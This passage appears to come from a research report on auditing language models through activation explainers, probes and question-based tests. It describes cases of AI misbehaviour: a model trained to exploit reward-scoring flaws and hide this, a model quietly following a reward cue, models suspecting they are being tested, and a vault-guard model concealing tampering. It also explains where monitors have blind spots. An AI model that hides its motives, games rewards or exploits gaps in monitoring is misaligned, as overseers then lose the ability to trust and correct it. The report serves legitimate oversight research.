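*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that training for reconstruction rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, but not text that distinguishes a true account of an activation from a false one. The paper describes a test in which a monitor has to pick a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives, each with one or two false claims. A language model that reads the conversation itself gets almost every case right, so the conversation contains enough information to identify the true account. The paper's theory predicts that a monitor using the activation and the reconstructor will fail to identify it.

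### How much of the text to believe

Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce explanations that contain false claims. When the target model was given a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. Deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable test of individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

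These checks apply to claims about the text the target had read. Claims about its thoughts need other evidence, which researchers can sometimes find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt was in English but the response was still in another language. The explanations had helped the researchers decide where to look, and these examples were evidence for their suspicion that did not depend on the explainer.

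It is harder to check whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect this suspicion, such as by making test prompts more realistic. Explanations mentioned testing more often when suspicion should have been higher, even if the model wrote nothing about being tested.

To measure this, they took explanations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned being tested. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

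These percentages are not probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned testing by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of responses in which the model had no suspicion. At one in 100, it would flag about 40%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. If an explainer mentions testing too readily in every condition, a comparison largely removes the bias. The bias remains if this tendency depends on the topic, as the two coding sessions about tests suggest it might.

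Asking an explainer a question can add another bias, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained activation oracles, and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

An oracle's confidence can also depend on which answers the auditor considers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained to keep a secret word out of their output, and compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate was the most accurate method and best separated right answers from wrong ones.

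But the list is part of the auditor's prior, since a word missing from it always gets zero probability. The list also affects the probabilities of the words on it. Suppose the oracle gives "moon" a score of 0.02 and "gold" a score of 0.01, and the auditor converts scores into probabilities by dividing by their sum. With only those two words on the list, "moon" gets 67%. If the auditor adds "ship", with a score of 0.06, "moon" falls to 22%.

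An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the target's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, where an oracle can fail to report information that is present in an activation. An auditor who finds no mention of tampering therefore needs to know whether the oracle mentions tampering when the target's activations definitely contain information about it.

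### Whose knowledge the text contains

An explainer can use its own broad knowledge of the world to fill in what an activation leaves out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether explainers' reports reflect the target's knowledge or their own.

They started with a test from earlier research, in which an explainer has to retrieve facts, such as a country's currency, from the target's activations. They compared two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), against an ordinary copy of the model that saw the original text but no activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained explainer, while LIT trains the explainer to answer questions.

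| Average accuracy | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral (8 billion parameters) | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact and was 8 percentage points behind on the other two. So an explainer could pass the original test by recovering what the target had read and answering from the explainer's own knowledge.

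To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues taught the target about invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes matched the stereotypes attached to their name, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that they could no longer be guessed from the names, accuracy fell to 3%, although the target had learned the shuffled facts. The explainer's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts. With made-up names and made-up answers, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

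In this report's notation, the explainer got a coarse variable X, the person's name, from the activation, and the human concept H was the person's country. The explainer supplied the within-cell weights from its own associations between names and countries. Its answer was therefore a translation under the explainer's prior, even though it looked like a report of the target's knowledge.

Li and colleagues later trained an explainer on the made-up facts. LIT's accuracy across the six questions averaged 24% when the target had also been trained on those facts and 27% when it had not. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers will be lucky guesses, and the two experiments may not be exactly comparable. But a target that was never trained on facts about the invented people can't be the source of correct answers about them.

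These experiments used fairly small models and methods older than natural language autoencoders. A verbaliser that receives no question has less to guess from. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with access to the full text would probably do well on their accuracy tests too. Those tests show that explanations improve during training, but not whose knowledge the explanations contain.

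The same uncertainty affects their most impressive result. They investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did this. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could discover the hidden motive without seeing any of the training data, and the explanations sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model they investigated, so it had learned from the same documents. An explanation that names the study can help an auditor quickly find out what the model learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the study when it wrote a particular answer.

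Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's newest models can solve harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

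### Changing the explainer and keeping the activations

Suppose an explainer writes "the camera in vault 7 is intact", although someone has tampered with it. The target may hold a false belief, or the explainer may have assumed that cameras are usually intact. To find out which, an auditor can save the target's activations and give them to explainers with different beliefs.

For example, the auditor could train one copy of the explainer on documents that describe the camera as intact, and another on documents that describe it as tampered with. Training two copies of the target in the same way gives four pairings of explainer and target. The table shows invented percentages of explanations that describe the camera as intact.

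| | Explainer taught "intact" | Explainer taught "tampered with" |
|---|---|---|
| Target taught "intact" | 95% | 15% |
| Target taught "tampered with" | 85% | 5% |

Changing the explainer moves the result by 80 percentage points, compared with 10 for changing the target, so these explanations mostly reflect the explainer's beliefs. If the figures were reversed, the auditor would have good evidence that the explainer could read this kind of belief from the target, and could then return to the original activations to see whether both explainers still described the camera as intact.

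Li and colleagues suggest a similar test that needs no special training. An auditor collects questions that the target and the explainer answer differently, then checks whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. The auditor can also use a blank or scrambled activation as a control. If the explainer gives the same answer with a blank as with the real activation, the real one has probably added nothing.

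Agreement between explainers is less informative than disagreement, because two explainers trained on similar text may share assumptions. An explainer from a different model family would help, but it might be unable to read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% for Llama explaining its own activations. The auditor should therefore include a question that any working explainer can answer, such as which vault the text mentioned.

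Newer methods may make such comparisons easier. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single explainer that reads several models through small adapters. When the researchers tested these parts separately, the adapter supplied most of the factual information from the activation, while training the explainer mainly improved how it carried out the task. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests whether several methods, given the same activation, find the same concept, one the target needs to complete a sentence. The methods include Oracle Lens, a recent explainer that describes activations in phrases.

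For the model with the hidden motive, a good control would be an explainer based on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had not yet read about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their explainers seem to transfer well between versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully. If the earlier explainer also described the hidden motive, the description could not have come from its own memory of the study.

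The swap shows where an explanation's content comes from, but not whether the target uses it. To test that, researchers can change the activation and watch the target's behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit included nothing about preferring odd numbers, so the effect probably came from what the model believed about the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the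 public version of the model.

### Tests made of questions

Auditors can question a model instead of examining its activations, much as teachers question students. A few good answers usually convince a teacher that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this works for people and whether it works for language models.

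Testing a concept with a few questions works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a question about the definition will expose it. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a "keystone" if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would and still pass, which Mancoridis and colleagues call "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

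Their condition for using human tests on models is that the two groups have the same set of possible interpretations. It would be enough for every misunderstanding a model could have to be one that a person could also have. For an auditor who works with probabilities, the condition becomes an assumption about a prior over mistakes:

probability of understanding after a pass = π(correct interpretation) / [π(correct interpretation) + π(mistakes that also pass)]

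Suppose a test catches every ordinary human mistake and no others. Before a student takes it, an auditor assigns a 50% chance that the student understands the concept, a 49.9% chance of an ordinary mistake and a 0.1% chance of a strange one. If the student passes, the chance of understanding rises to 99.8%. For a model, the auditor starts with the same 50% chance of understanding, but a 30% chance of an ordinary mistake and a 20% chance of a strange one. If the model gives the same answers as the student, its chance of understanding rises to only 71%, because the auditor's prior gave strange mistakes more weight.

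Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples of the concept, produce its own and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They gave wrong answers on about 27.5% of the recognition tasks, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

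The models also sometimes contradicted themselves. One model could explain a rhyme scheme, write a poem that broke it, and then recognise that the poem didn't rhyme. It is unclear which of these answers shows the model's understanding of the concept. Requiring some correct uses as well as a definition improved the tests only modestly.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, which is weaker evidence than giving people the full test. Even if newer models score better, an audit would still need a prior over mistakes, because a more capable model could still make rare errors that no human test covers.

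A false answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" could come from an unusual concept instead of a false belief about events. An assistant might know that a thief has taken the stone and left a recording, but count a diamond on the screen as "in the vault". To help expose this, an auditor could ask where the stone is, whether the picture is live and whether the owner could pick up the diamond. If the assistant answers those questions correctly and still says that the diamond is in the vault, the mistake is in how it uses the words.

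### What an audit report should include

An audit report that gives only a conclusion, such as "the model knew about the tampering", hides most of what a reader needs to judge it. Suppose a language model guards the vault and writes that all is well, but a probe for tampering goes off. The auditor wants to know whether the model had registered the tampering. A useful report would have five entries:

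| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable detected | The probe's score on the last word of the reply was above a threshold set in advance |
| Translation used | Bayes' rule, with the probe going off in 80% of cases where the model has registered tampering and 4% where it hasn't |
| Prior assumed | The model registers tampering on 5% of similar nights, which gives an answer of 51% |
| Range under other priors | 17% if the prior is 1%, and 95% if it is 50% |
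| Observation that would narrow the range | A second probe with the same error rates and independent errors; if it also goes off, the range becomes 80% to 99.8% |

For the second entry, the auditor has to estimate the probe's error rates from staged cases, because nobody can observe directly whether a model has registered something. If the model responds to staged thefts differently from real ones, the 80% may be wrong. The last entry also depends on the two probes making independent errors. If both react to the same flicker in the camera feed, the second probe adds almost no evidence.

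The prior also needs a source, such as inspections of similar systems. The auditor should choose the set of priors used to produce the range before seeing the result, because otherwise a developer could pick a set that gives a reassuring answer. If the owner also wants to know whether the diamond itself is safe, the report needs a second translation with its own prior. In the four-world vault, the owner's weights give a 50% chance that the diamond is there when there has been tampering and the screen still shows it.

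An auditor who uses an explainer should report which model the explainer was built from, what it was trained on and what question it was asked, because these largely determine its prior. The auditor should also report the explainer's answer without the activation and the result of using a different explainer. If the explainer found no sign of tampering, the auditor should report how often it detects tampering that is present.

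All of this takes money and time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours, for the main stage of training an explainer for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Training a second explainer from scratch for comparison would double that. The explainer writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of text, while explaining a sample of 50 would produce 25,000. A sample can miss the important moment, which may have happened in a blackmail test where the explanations mentioned testing less often than the model's own writing did.

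A probe needs only a short calculation for each token, so a developer could run one on every conversation and use the explainers only on those it flags. The human work is harder to reduce, because people have to stage the thefts, check the labels and grade the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 explanations by hand to check the automatic grader for a single measure, and agreed with it 97% of the time.
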